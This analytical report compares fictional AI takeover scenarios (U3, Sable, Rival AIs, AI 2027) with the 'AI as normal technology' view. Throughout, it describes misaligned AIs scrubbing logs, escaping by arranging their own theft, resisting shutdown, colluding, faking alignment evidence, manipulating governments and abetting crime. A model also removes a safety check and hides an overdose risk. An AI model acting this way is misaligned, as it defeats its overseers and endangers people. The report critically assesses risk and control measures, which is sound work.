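The hidden bases are the hardest part of U3's plan to believe. Within a few months, it has to buy excavators, machine tools, AI hardware and weapons, ship them to every major continent and install them without alarming anyone. Clymer has U3 hide the sites from satellites under large canopies and later add decoys. These measures wouldn't keep suppliers, customs officers or neighbours from becoming suspicious, or shorten the months it normally takes to build a factory.

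U3 partly gets around this because the bases start with simple products, such as radios, cameras and protective suits, which people can make by hand. It barely uses robots at first. In August 2026, humans in the story outnumber robots by a million to one, which implies about 8,000 robots worldwide.

The reader who objected to the pathogen also doubted that 3 per cent of humanity could maintain the industries that U3 needs. Three per cent is about 240 million people, which is more than Timothy B. Lee thinks an AI would need, but he argues that the people also have to be in the right places. If the AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Most of Clymer's survivors are scattered and starving, and U3's soldiers have to collect them house by house.

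Cotra's lower figure of a few thousand people assumes that millions of robots do most of the work, and U3 has no such workforce in 2027. It would have to rely on stored chips and whatever its recruits can build for the next four years. Clymer says only that industry "quickly recovers".

Sable's plan is much more convincing on this point. Nine-tenths of humanity is still alive six months into the epidemic, so power stations and chip factories keep running, and people build the robots openly because they need workers. But the plan is slower, and for about three years a rival AI could overtake Sable or somebody could discover what it is doing.

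At the end, Sable stops depending on ordinary industry by inventing tiny self-copying machines. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the ending their best guess at what is physically possible, but accept that the specific technologies are speculative. The takeover doesn't depend on them because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, Sable could instead wait until it had enough robots and automated factories to keep the power running.

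### Would more caution or more time help?

Both takeovers start with a company that ignores warning signs. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call Galvanic's carelessness "one of the weakest points in the story", because the company could simply have connected fewer chips. But they expect actual companies to make more and sillier mistakes than Galvanic does. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* adds that the most reckless company decides the outcome, because a superintelligence still gets built if three companies refuse to build one and a fourth goes ahead.

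In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu object that the book relies on "vague theoretical arguments" and long parables, including the whole Sable story, instead of evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree about the story. They say in *Why did you pick this setup?* that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on the details of the plot. Sable therefore illustrates how a secret takeover could work, and readers who reject those arguments have little reason to think it likely.

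On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares sketch another possible beginning, in which AI gradually improves and spreads through the economy. People fix its odd behaviour as it appears, and things are mostly fine. Then, one ordinary day, the AIs become able to cut humans out by working together. In this version, adoption could be as slow as the critics expect, which would give people many more years to notice the danger but also make them much more dependent on AI by the time it could act.

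In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that extra years would help only if humanity used them to change course. They think a superintelligence would find another way to act even if governments greatly improved computer security and made laboratories screen the DNA they produce. They argue that the only realistic time to stop it is before anyone builds it.

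This is persuasive for the superintelligence at the end of the book, but less so for Sable in its first three years. In that period Sable needs other people's laboratories, at least 2,000 chips and a way to pay for them, and each of these gives defenders something to look for. It also never gets into the military laboratories that keep their networks disconnected.

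## Rival AIs (2026): governments adopt a system they have reason to distrust

U3 and Sable have to take power by theft or deception because no government offers it to them. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), many governments let an escaped AI aim their missiles within a month, even though the US government has announced that the AI is probably misaligned. Steven Veld wrote the scenario as a fellow of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and the project published it on 11 January 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events and broadly agree that they are at least plausible.

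Veld makes two main changes to *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists attempts to shut it down. In his comments on Veld's scenario, Kokotajlo says that Agent-4 just "rolls over and dies" in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and he admits that this was a flaw.

Veld keeps the dates of *AI 2027* so that the effects of these changes are easier to see. He thinks much of the story would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035 if AI improved as quickly then. He also makes some smaller changes, assuming that alignment is slightly easier, the US government is somewhat more competent, and the AIs rely more on persuasion.

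### Four deaths in a hospital

In May 2027, executives argue about whether to sell their best models. Some want to save computing power for research and give engineers more time to fix faults. Others reply that the first company on the market will get the revenue and investment it needs to keep building data centres. The second group wins, and the companies release agents that can do a large share of software engineering and other remote work. Unemployment and profits then rise sharply.

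A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update the software in its medication dispensers. Neuro-2 removes a rarely triggered safety check to make the software faster. Weeks later, during a busy period, the dispensers give out extra doses and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find in the logs that Neuro-2 had identified the overdose risk and didn't tell the engineers. The company immediately takes Neuro-2 off the market.

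Neuro-2's fault came from its training, not from a plot against anyone. Training rewarded it for fast code but never exposed it to the conditions that caused the overdose, so the habit went uncorrected. Customers can discover such faults by using a product, though here they do so through terrible harm. They couldn't have discovered Agent-4's disloyalty that way.

In the story, the deaths still lead to improvements in safety. Congress requires the companies to give their most advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing, and approves $1.5 billion for safety research. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4 to 9 per cent, while OpenBrain stays at 3 per cent. NeuroMorph's research on reading models' internal activity then helps Elaris train Elara-3, which is nearly as capable as OpenBrain's models and turns out to be aligned.

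### The order to end Agent-4

Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to catch it and prepares for this in September. If it copied itself onto the internet, it would have few computers, no alibi and no allies. Instead, it uses its role in guarding OpenBrain's network to let the next group of Chinese hackers steal Agent-4.

At the Chinese company DeepCent, an AI called Deep-1 already handles security, writes the training code and decides which experiments to run. Staff give it the stolen copy of Agent-4 to study. Deep-1, which is also misaligned, gets around the company's monitoring, talks to Agent-4 and agrees to work with it. Hundreds of thousands of copies of the two AIs soon work together across DeepCent's research, and Deep-1 improves so much that the company renames it Deep-2.

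In October, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo about Agent-4, as in *AI 2027*. Elaris and NeuroMorph merge, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Isolated copies spend a week on hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against people. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to everything suspicious that Elara-3 has done.

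Human scientists find the results ambiguous. They also conclude that more training would probably not fix a model that was hiding its goals, so the government can't rely on retraining Agent-4. The White House decides that it can't keep running a system that is "more likely than not to be misaligned", and the President orders OpenBrain to shut down every copy. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, fear of China was enough to keep Agent-4 running. Here the United States has Elara-3 to fall back on, so it loses much less by shutting Agent-4 down.

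China freezes its copies of Agent-4 as well, since Deep-2 is now almost as good. Before the freeze, Agent-4 sends itself to a few cryptocurrency-mining sites and small cloud companies around the world.

### An offer to the countries left behind

In November, the President forces OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to Elaris, where over 300,000 automated researchers are improving Elara-3. Agent-4 decides it needs countries of its own. On 5 November it publishes its weights on every platform it can reach, so any government with enough computers can run it, and then writes to the leaders of several dozen countries.

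Agent-4 admits that these leaders have reason to be wary of it, but argues that they should be warier of the United States, which will have superintelligence within a year and could then dominate everyone. It claims that Washington shut it down for refusing to serve American power. It tells the leaders that they can watch what it does and switch it off at any time if they host it, and that they will fall behind neighbours that accept if they decline. It also lets the more corruptible leaders know that it can help them personally.

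The United States threatens any country hosting Agent-4 with trade restrictions and offers the others a share in 15 per cent of its AI computing power. They can use a stronger version of Elara-3 than the public one if they let American inspectors check their large data centres for Agent-4. The closest allies also get limited votes on the committee that oversees American AI, and they accept quickly. Over a dozen countries refuse, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan. The offer would leave them dependent on the United States, which doesn't promise them access to later models.

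Their fear of dependence is probably the most realistic part of the scenario. In June 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, an American export-control directive made Anthropic bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a similar worry about the restricted cybersecurity models that Anthropic and OpenAI released that spring. A few institutions got access, but most governments and central banks did not. Those without access could end up relying on American firms for their defence.

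Some countries might also try to slow the leaders down, as Agent-4's hosts do. In *The Awareness Gap*, the policy writer Anton Leicht suggests that countries with poor prospects in an AI-driven economy could restrict part of the chip supply chain, such as the machines made by the Dutch company ASML, or pass rules that slow the spread of AI. These measures are much milder than threatening to bomb data centres, as some governments do in Veld's story.

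But a country that fears dependence on America does not have to take in a fugitive AI. ORF Middle East reports that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business uses and much cheaper than American ones. The governments in Veld's scenario have no comparable alternative, because Agent-4 is far ahead of anything else they could run themselves.

Governments that host Agent-4 also get less independence than they think. Nobody in Washington can withdraw a file stored on their servers, but Agent-4 can refuse a task or deliberately do it badly, and it has learned to keep its goals through any retraining. A government could still switch it off, but by then Agent-4 might be running the country's defences.

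### From low-stakes tasks to missiles in a month

The host governments start by giving Agent-4 low-stakes tasks. To get more important ones, Agent-4 makes their problems worse. It helps hackers, terrorists and organised criminals, and crime then falls sharply for governments that use it for policing and cyberdefence. If somebody discovers its part in a crime, it claims that the criminals tricked it past its safeguards. Sable similarly uses a virus to create demand for itself. Veld counts freedom to break the law as one advantage of a misaligned AI, because Elara-3 would probably have had to ask permission before trying anything like this.

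Agent-4 and Deep-2 also use tens of thousands of fake accounts to spread hostility to the United States. Some hosts attack American AI companies' computers with Agent-4's help, and the United States strikes back. Soon most of the world expects a war. Many governments then put Agent-4 in charge of targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles. Where governments refuse, it breaks into whatever military software it can reach and installs backdoors. It fails to get into any country's nuclear command system.

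All this happens between 5 November and 4 December. No other scenario in this group requires governments to move so quickly. In *AI 2027*, American commanders had been talking to Agent-5 since December 2027 when they rushed it into the armed forces in 2028, and an American company had built it and vouched for it. The governments in *Rival AIs* hand weapons to a foreign AI that they have known for less than four weeks and that its own country has condemned.

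The early steps are believable. A ministry with a data centre could download Agent-4 and have it sorting documents or looking for hackers within days. Putting it in charge of missile targeting within a month would be much harder, because engineers would have to connect it to each kind of weapon and officers would have to stop choosing targets themselves. Agent-4 could write most of the software, though, and a president who expected war within weeks might overrule his generals. This is conceivable in one desperate country, but Veld has it happen in many at once.

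A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog similarly complained that the scenario relies too much on governments' willingness to give up power. Veld replied to the reader's point about attacks on chip factories but not to this one. Kokotajlo thinks the sequence is a bit too fast and too optimistic, but takes it seriously because such things happen quite often in the project's tabletop exercises. The exercises are weak support, since they have no procurement process to slow an army down.

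Agent-4 could make up for some of the missing adoption by hacking the software of armies that refuse to use it. But adoption also gives it large data centres and regular conversations with the people in charge. Veld thinks governments that take its advice would make steadily worse decisions, because the advice subtly serves Agent-4.

### Why these AIs can't wait

Even with all these weapons, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, and much of that chance depends on getting people to fight one another. Veld doesn't derive the figure, so readers can infer little from it except that he expects such an attempt to fail.

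Agent-5 could wait for years because it faced no serious opponent. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would gain weapons by waiting, but Elara-3 has far more computing power and would soon surpass them. Deep-1 was already in this position in October. A reader asked why it gave so much of DeepCent's computing power to a smarter AI that might displace it. Veld answered that Deep-1 was nearly certain to lose to the leading American model otherwise, and that DeepCent's staff trusted Deep-1 more than an American AI and could still shut Agent-4 down. He conceded that a slower merger would have been more rational, and that he had made it abrupt partly to keep the story short.

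*AI 2027 Response*, which appeared before Veld's scenario, doubts that two AIs could form such a partnership. A weaker AI can't easily check whether a stronger one is cheating, and people might notice while the two are working out an agreement. Veld answers that neither AI can seize power alone, so each keeps needing the other. This holds for a few months in his story but would stop holding if one AI got far enough ahead.

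On 4 December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China threaten nuclear retaliation if the United States doesn't stop its AI development. American leaders are inclined to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 persuades them to make a deal, since the AIs behind these governments don't fear retaliation as people do. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and goes no further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 realise they probably won't get the world war they wanted, so they secretly contact Elara-3 and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of space.

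Deep-2 gets half of it, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 keeps the last quarter for the United States and its allies. For two AIs with a one-in-ten chance of winning everything, a promise of three-quarters is a very good deal. The stronger side's decision to settle for so little is harder to understand. Veld explains that Elara-3 wants to avoid mass death and prefers a small, safe share to a gamble. That could be sensible if most wars against the two AIs would kill a large part of humanity, but he doesn't estimate this.

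A reader objected that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to reveal their biological weapons to make the threat credible, and so lose the advantage of secrecy. Veld replied that without a deal the two AIs would attack immediately, leaving Elara-3 almost no time to disarm them. Their hurry makes them easier to beat but also more dangerous, because an AI that expects to lose soon has little reason to hold back, even from an attack that will probably fail.

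The three AIs agree to design Consensus-1, an AI that will enforce both a public arms-control treaty and the secret division of space. The White House knows about the division, but most governments don't. Making enough chips for Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. For the first few months, inspectors enforce the treaty by keeping about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power switched off, which throws the economy into disarray. Tamper-resistant devices on the servers then let auditors confirm that nobody is training new AIs, and from the spring of 2028 the data centres gradually come back online.

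By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, which is the closest the story comes to a point of no return. People keep Earth and a quarter of space but permanently lose the rest, so the outcome is less than a full takeover. Veld considers it just as plausible that the deal collapses and the AIs attack. He chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to work out.

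Slow governments would hurt the AIs more in this scenario than in *AI 2027*. By early December, the United States has already regained a narrow lead. If the host countries had spent six months testing Agent-4 before giving it any weapons, Elara-3 would have been far ahead by the end. Agent-4 and Deep-2 could still have threatened a great deal of harm through Deep-2's influence over the Chinese armed forces and the viruses that terrorist groups were starting to make for the two AIs, but they would probably have had to accept a smaller share.

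The American government also quickly comes to rely on an AI. In late October, Elara-3 is under extreme restrictions because nobody is sure it is aligned. By December, it is changing the President's mind about war and negotiating with enemy AIs where no human can listen. It reports everything honestly, but if the October tests had been wrong about it, the White House would have had no good way to find out.

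### Whether early release protects people

Veld says a close race between companies gives them less time for safety, leads them to sell powerful models sooner, and produces a wider variety of AIs. He gives the lack of time little weight in his story because OpenBrain uses only 3 per cent of its computing power for alignment in *AI 2027* anyway. He thinks early sales probably reduce the risk, since people see what the models can do and demand more scrutiny. More variety could help or hurt, because it makes both an aligned AI and a misaligned one more likely.

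Veld treats quick commercial adoption as a partial defence against takeover. This is reasonable for a model like Neuro-2, whose mistakes investigators can trace, but not for Agent-4, whose hosts see falling crime rates and better cyberdefence until the crisis.

The defence also requires people to react, and one reader argued that they wouldn't. He cited two polls that ranked AI as the least important issue, and guessed that an AI would have to kill about 10,000 people by accident before attitudes shifted as they do in the story. He thought the public would then demand a ban or a pause and show little interest in alignment. Veld accepted that people may not care until it is too late, but pointed out that the most drastic measures in his scenario come from the President, whom the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies brief directly. He added that members of Congress could support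 regulation without making AI their top issue.

Veld's scenario also depends on one company getting alignment right in time. He says he is more optimistic about this than the rest of the AI Futures Project, and that this is partly why Elaris succeeds. Without Elara-3, the White House would have had nothing to replace Agent-4 with in October, and the two misaligned AIs would have had no stronger rival to hurry them.

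Another reader on the AI Futures Project's blog doubted that the United States would destroy Agent-4. He expected the government to announce a shutdown, classify the weights and keep the system as a secret cyberweapon. Officials would have an obvious motive, since in November, when the United States has fallen behind China, Agent-4 is still better at hacking than Elara-3. The first military to use Agent-4 might then be that of the United States, the country with the best evidence against it.

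## The objection that institutions adopt too slowly

In Steven Veld's scenario, many governments let an escaped AI aim their missiles within a month. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think organisations take far longer to trust a new technology with anything dangerous. They argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. It happened to come out two weeks after *AI 2027*, and people have compared the two ever since.

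Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean something like electricity or the internet, which both transformed the world over decades while people stayed in control of them. They expect the same of AI.

### From a laboratory to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages. In the first, researchers invent a method, such as the language model. In the second, innovation, companies turn it into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and in the last stage, diffusion, organisations and laws adjust. Narayanan's example, in slides for a World Bank conference, starts with language models, followed by AI code editors. Individuals then use the editors to make simple apps, and eventually software may become extremely personalised.

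Every stage between research and widespread use takes time, and faster research shortens only the first. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. Owners had to find out by experiment what worked, though no law had stopped them from making these changes earlier.

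Developers also need to see a product in use before they can improve it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because each version had to drive on real roads to collect data for the next, and safety limited how fast companies could expand the trials. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, by contrast, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

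Narayanan and Kapoor say this argument would hold even if AI research sped up without limit. They think the benefits and risks come mainly from using AI, not from developing it.

### Dangerous jobs come last

In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these tools still rely on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. They argue that a major reason is safety, since it is hard to anticipate every situation that will arise in use when testing a complicated model.

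A sepsis detection tool made by the health software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so it was partly copying the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misaligned AI. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner shuts it down and has it redesigned. They conclude that an AI that takes orders too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone gave it a major one. They call this "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology", not a lucky accident.

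This fits Neuro-2, the hospital model in Veld's story. A longer trial in a less critical job might well have exposed its tendency to sacrifice safety for speed.

### What the sceptics do not claim

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) corrected several misreadings of their view. They don't claim that AI is unimportant or that its effects will be easy to predict, and they don't expect its capabilities to hit a wall. Many readers warmed to the view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, but Narayanan and Kapoor told those readers they might have misunderstood it. The view concerns what happens after a capability exists, so a breakthrough wouldn't refute it.

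The guide also separates two arguments that critics of takeover scenarios often treat as one. The economic argument is that better AI won't remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Narayanan and Kapoor say a reader can accept either argument without the other. Someone who dismisses a takeover just because companies are slow to change their software is therefore making a stronger claim about slow adoption than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

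Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI's effects on society harder to predict than its technical progress, because these effects emerge from complex interactions between people and technology. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. According to the guide, his predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but he has conceded that those about its social effects were broadly wrong. This is one essay by one forecaster, but it suggests that the technical forecasts in *AI 2027* deserve more trust than its forecasts of how officials and generals will act.

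Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong. They say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, where each AI builds a better successor.

### A company needs nobody's permission

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), largely Scott Alexander's work, replies that the only adopters who matter much in *AI 2027* are the AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the armed forces. The companies come first, and they face hardly any of the usual barriers because they are lightly regulated, employ experts, and already use their own models. A company with superintelligence can also use it to influence officials and cut red tape.

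This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks OpenBrain would hesitate to use Agent-4. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a company could build Agent-4 without years of outside use. They argue that to advance economics or medicine, an AI has to learn from experiments on people and organisations, and that societies won't let such experiments expand freely. They also think AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, as when the field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models, for decades.

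Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes friction within AI research itself. As a company adds more computing power and AI agents to a problem, more of the work is lost or repeated, so progress may be closer to linear than explosive. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor added an essay to their list, *At a glance*, arguing from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. This evidence is early, and companies will soon replace the models studied.

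The AI Futures Project answers the self-driving example by noting that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. On this view, self-driving has taken two decades because current AI needs so many examples, and future AI may need fewer. There is no obvious reason why machines should always learn more slowly than people. But a teenager has spent sixteen years moving around in the world before the first lesson, so the comparison makes driving look easier than it is.

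An AI doesn't have to be good at everything to be dangerous. Hacking is more like chess than driving, because an AI can practise it quickly on computers and see at once whether it worked. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and no outside organisation had to adopt them first. This counts against the claim that AI's risks come from deployment rather than development. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a company's own tests and research are a kind of deployment, but that kind can begin the day a model is ready.

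### An official can ask a question today

The AI Futures Project thinks the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted, and that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious ones. A hospital may spend months in meetings before it buys a sepsis tool, but a doctor there can immediately ask ChatGPT whether anything looks wrong with a treatment plan. Because a chatbot is general and works in ordinary language, a politician can consult it as easily as he would consult an aide.

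The project's most striking example is American trade policy. In April 2025, several media outlets suggested that AI had worked out President Trump's tariffs, because popular chatbots recommended much the same formula. The government denies this but won't say who did the calculation. The episode illustrates how little a government would have to change to use AI this way, since one member of staff could do it in one sitting, but it is not good evidence that anyone did.

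Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access to a tool is not the same as diffusion. Most doctors may use AI, but often to transcribe notes, and in one 2024 survey only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Those who did used it sensibly, to catch errors. Malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from letting AI decide.

Hospitals have these safeguards, but a president's private conversations with an adviser mostly don't. No regulator tests the advice, and nobody loses a licence for following it. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 needs only an adviser's access to the president in December 2027, so the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would hardly slow it.

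They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, this would offer limited protection. The officials in *AI 2027* think trusting Agent-5 is in their interest, since it helps their careers and keeps America ahead of China. Agent-5 has to mislead them about itself without having to change what they want.

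The reply is weaker for armies and factories. The AI Futures Project's evidence about the armed forces is that the Pentagon signed contracts with four AI companies in 2025, which shows that it intends to use AI but not for what purpose. The project also concedes that industry faces more barriers than offices do, especially where adoption requires building robots and refitting factories.

### What a race can and can't suspend

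Lifland and Kapoor debated their views in public in May 2025. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a summary of the debate, dkalish describes how *AI 2027* answers the objection that diffusion will be slow. In the scenario, profit and fear of China lead governments to open special economic zones where many of the obstacles don't apply. dkalish adds that competition with China is prominent in the scenario but somewhat absent from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which may be a blind spot in the essay.

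The essay treats races as an old problem. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies competed by neglecting safety while others suffered the harm. Regulators ended these races by making the companies pay for that harm. With self-driving cars, caution has even been good business. Waymo has a strong safety culture and leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

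Narayanan and Kapoor see no clear reason for countries to race to adopt AI carelessly, because most of the accidents would happen at home. They compare AI in civilian use to nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not reactors, and fear of local accidents turned many people against reactors. They wrote in 2025 that American talk of a race with China was about building models, and that they had seen no matching rush to adopt AI.

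Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and it needs deeper study. This is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but it excludes the area most relevant to this report, since Aschenbrenner, the AI Futures Project and Veld all expect race pressure to be strongest in the armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that military AI is a concern, and their own comparison suggests that a race is likely in weapons.

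Their civilian examples also depend on accidents that people can see and trace to a cause. They acknowledge that social media went differently. TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. One difference from transport is that researchers still disagree about which harms the algorithms cause. An AI that carefully avoided accidents while gaining influence would be even harder to blame.

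*Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman's comparison of the two views in Second Thoughts, suggests that bold early adopters might outcompete cautious ones, and mentions Uber's disregard for taxi laws. Uber's history supports both sides, since the company prospered by ignoring the rules for taxis but failed with self-driving cars, where customers and regulators could see the danger. An AI adviser that seems to work well would be more like the taxi service.

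The sceptics' objection still has force for factories. The owners of the first electric factories had to learn how to organise the work, and waiving permits within a special economic zone would not remove that kind of delay. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 works out how to organise the work and tells each worker what to do. A race with China explains why governments would let it try, but the zones succeed quickly only if Agent-5 can replace years of trial and error.

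### A disloyal AI in a trial job

Agent-4 would pass a trial in a minor role because it understands what its owner wants, even though its goals differ from its owner's. The paperclip robot fails its trial because it lacks that understanding.

Narayanan and Kapoor call this possibility "deceptive alignment" and describe it as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They say developers have several advantages over a deceptive AI, including the ability to examine its internal workings and use other AIs to help detect lies. An AI that evaded detection would still have to get past the security of whatever it attacked.

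The AI Futures Project responds with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all security threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and not-Mossad. In the joke, a good password stops most criminals, but nothing stops Mossad. The project thinks ordinary controls would work on AI that is about as capable as people but fail against a superintelligence. Besides using passwords, intelligence agencies try to make sure their own employees aren't enemy spies, which is closer to alignment than to control.

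The analogy is about a superintelligence, and Agent-4 is not yet one when OpenBrain decides whether to keep it. At that stage the sceptics' more modest methods could help a great deal. These include least privilege (giving a program or person only the access a task requires), making actions reversible, and having simpler, more reliable AIs supervise more capable ones. Limits on access work even if nobody suspects the AI, but OpenBrain breaks the rule of least privilege when it lets Agent-4 guard its network.

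The AI Futures Project accepts that controls can gain time, and in its slowdown ending a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. The two sides disagree largely about whether people would keep such controls once they became expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to favour controls, because a poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. This is convincing for an AI that makes mistakes, but Agent-5's work is excellent, so the controls appear to cost money without bringing any benefit.

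Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that keeping a human in the loop would work. They write that if a person must approve every action, either that person will end up as a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor will win. Aschenbrenner predicted much the same for the armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer monitoring that calls on people only when something looks wrong, but Agent-5 in AI 2027 is very good at making sure that nothing looks wrong.

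### Where the two sides agree

Newman reduces Narayanan and Kapoor's position to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to an AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is that people won't abandon caution and take humans out of the loop. Unlike *AI 2027*, which forecasts what people will do, *AI as Normal Technology* also recommends what they should do. Its claim that institutions will be careful with AI is partly advice, which a frightened government could ignore.

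At a workshop in July 2025, some members of the two groups spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. His co-authors were Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen.

They all agree that nobody has solved alignment and that AIs will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. People should therefore treat every AI as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. In particular, no current AI should have autonomous control over critical systems, which for them include data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions. By early 2028, Agent-5 has gained great influence over all of these except nuclear weapons.

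This is a shared view of what people should do, and it isn't a prediction that they will do it. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* authors add that they might hand important decisions to AIs later, if someone had rigorously shown the AIs to be aligned or adequately controlled. Agent-5 has faked such evidence, and OpenBrain's committee believes it.

They expected fairly little drama up to 2029. They thought "strong AGI", an AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before then. They expected that until it arrived, AI would spread gradually, as industries became convinced that it was reliable. None of them would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, an AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They also thought AI might still be unfit for work where a single failure is unacceptable.

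At the time, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts earlier, so its members may no longer agree with everything in the article. It also said that before strong AGI, AI wouldn't be able to work on its own for long periods. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote a post with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, criticising Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google hadn't released the code. But they accepted that there was growing evidence of agents working on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

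The deepest disagreement in Asterisk is about where strong AGI would come from. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, think a company could reach it by automating its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would have to develop through long use in the world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The two groups also disagree about control, which the first group expects to fail as AIs become increasingly superhuman.

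But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, things would not be normal, and their framework would have failed or stopped being useful. This concession matters because most of the takeover scenarios begin with such an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to *AI 2027* is that Agent-5 wouldn't exist in 2027, and they offer much less reason to think that slow institutions would hold it back if it did.

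Both groups agree that if AI did improve very rapidly in secret, it would be dangerous and perhaps catastrophic. They want companies to publish what their newest models can do and governments to watch for secret acceleration. They also agree that the spread of AI products through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about AI's weaknesses by using it.

### The restatement of 2026

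In another newsletter essay that May, Kapoor and Narayanan answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who had written about their theory in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). They say Thompson accepts that AI is changing the job market slowly but thinks its dangers are abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action, such as restrictions on what companies may release.

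They reply that their argument about jobs depends on slow diffusion, but their argument about misuse never did, because an attacker doesn't have to persuade an organisation to adopt anything. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Narayanan had made a broader claim in an interview that year, Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, saying that many bottlenecks stand between AI's capabilities and its effects, "both good and bad".

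In their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan make the objection more carefully and concede more. They were writing about human attackers, but U3 and Sable are in the same position as those attackers when they steal computing power or set up laboratories. Slow adoption wouldn't protect anyone from those thefts. In their original essay, Kapoor and Narayanan already relied on other defences against a misaligned AI that escapes, such as better computer security and hardened infrastructure.

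They call this approach resilience and prefer it to restricting the technology, because rivals can match the most advanced models within months. They admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in it, and partly blame a federal government that is slow to adapt. The same slowness that may delay the adoption of AI also delays these defences.

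## How fast governments, armed forces and companies adopted AI, 2024 to 2026

In December 2025, the US Defense Department gave about three million soldiers and civilian staff access to an AI chatbot in a single day. In February 2026, it announced that it would add a second chatbot, ChatGPT, but doing so took until the end of August. These two rollouts could support opposite views about how quickly governments adopt AI.

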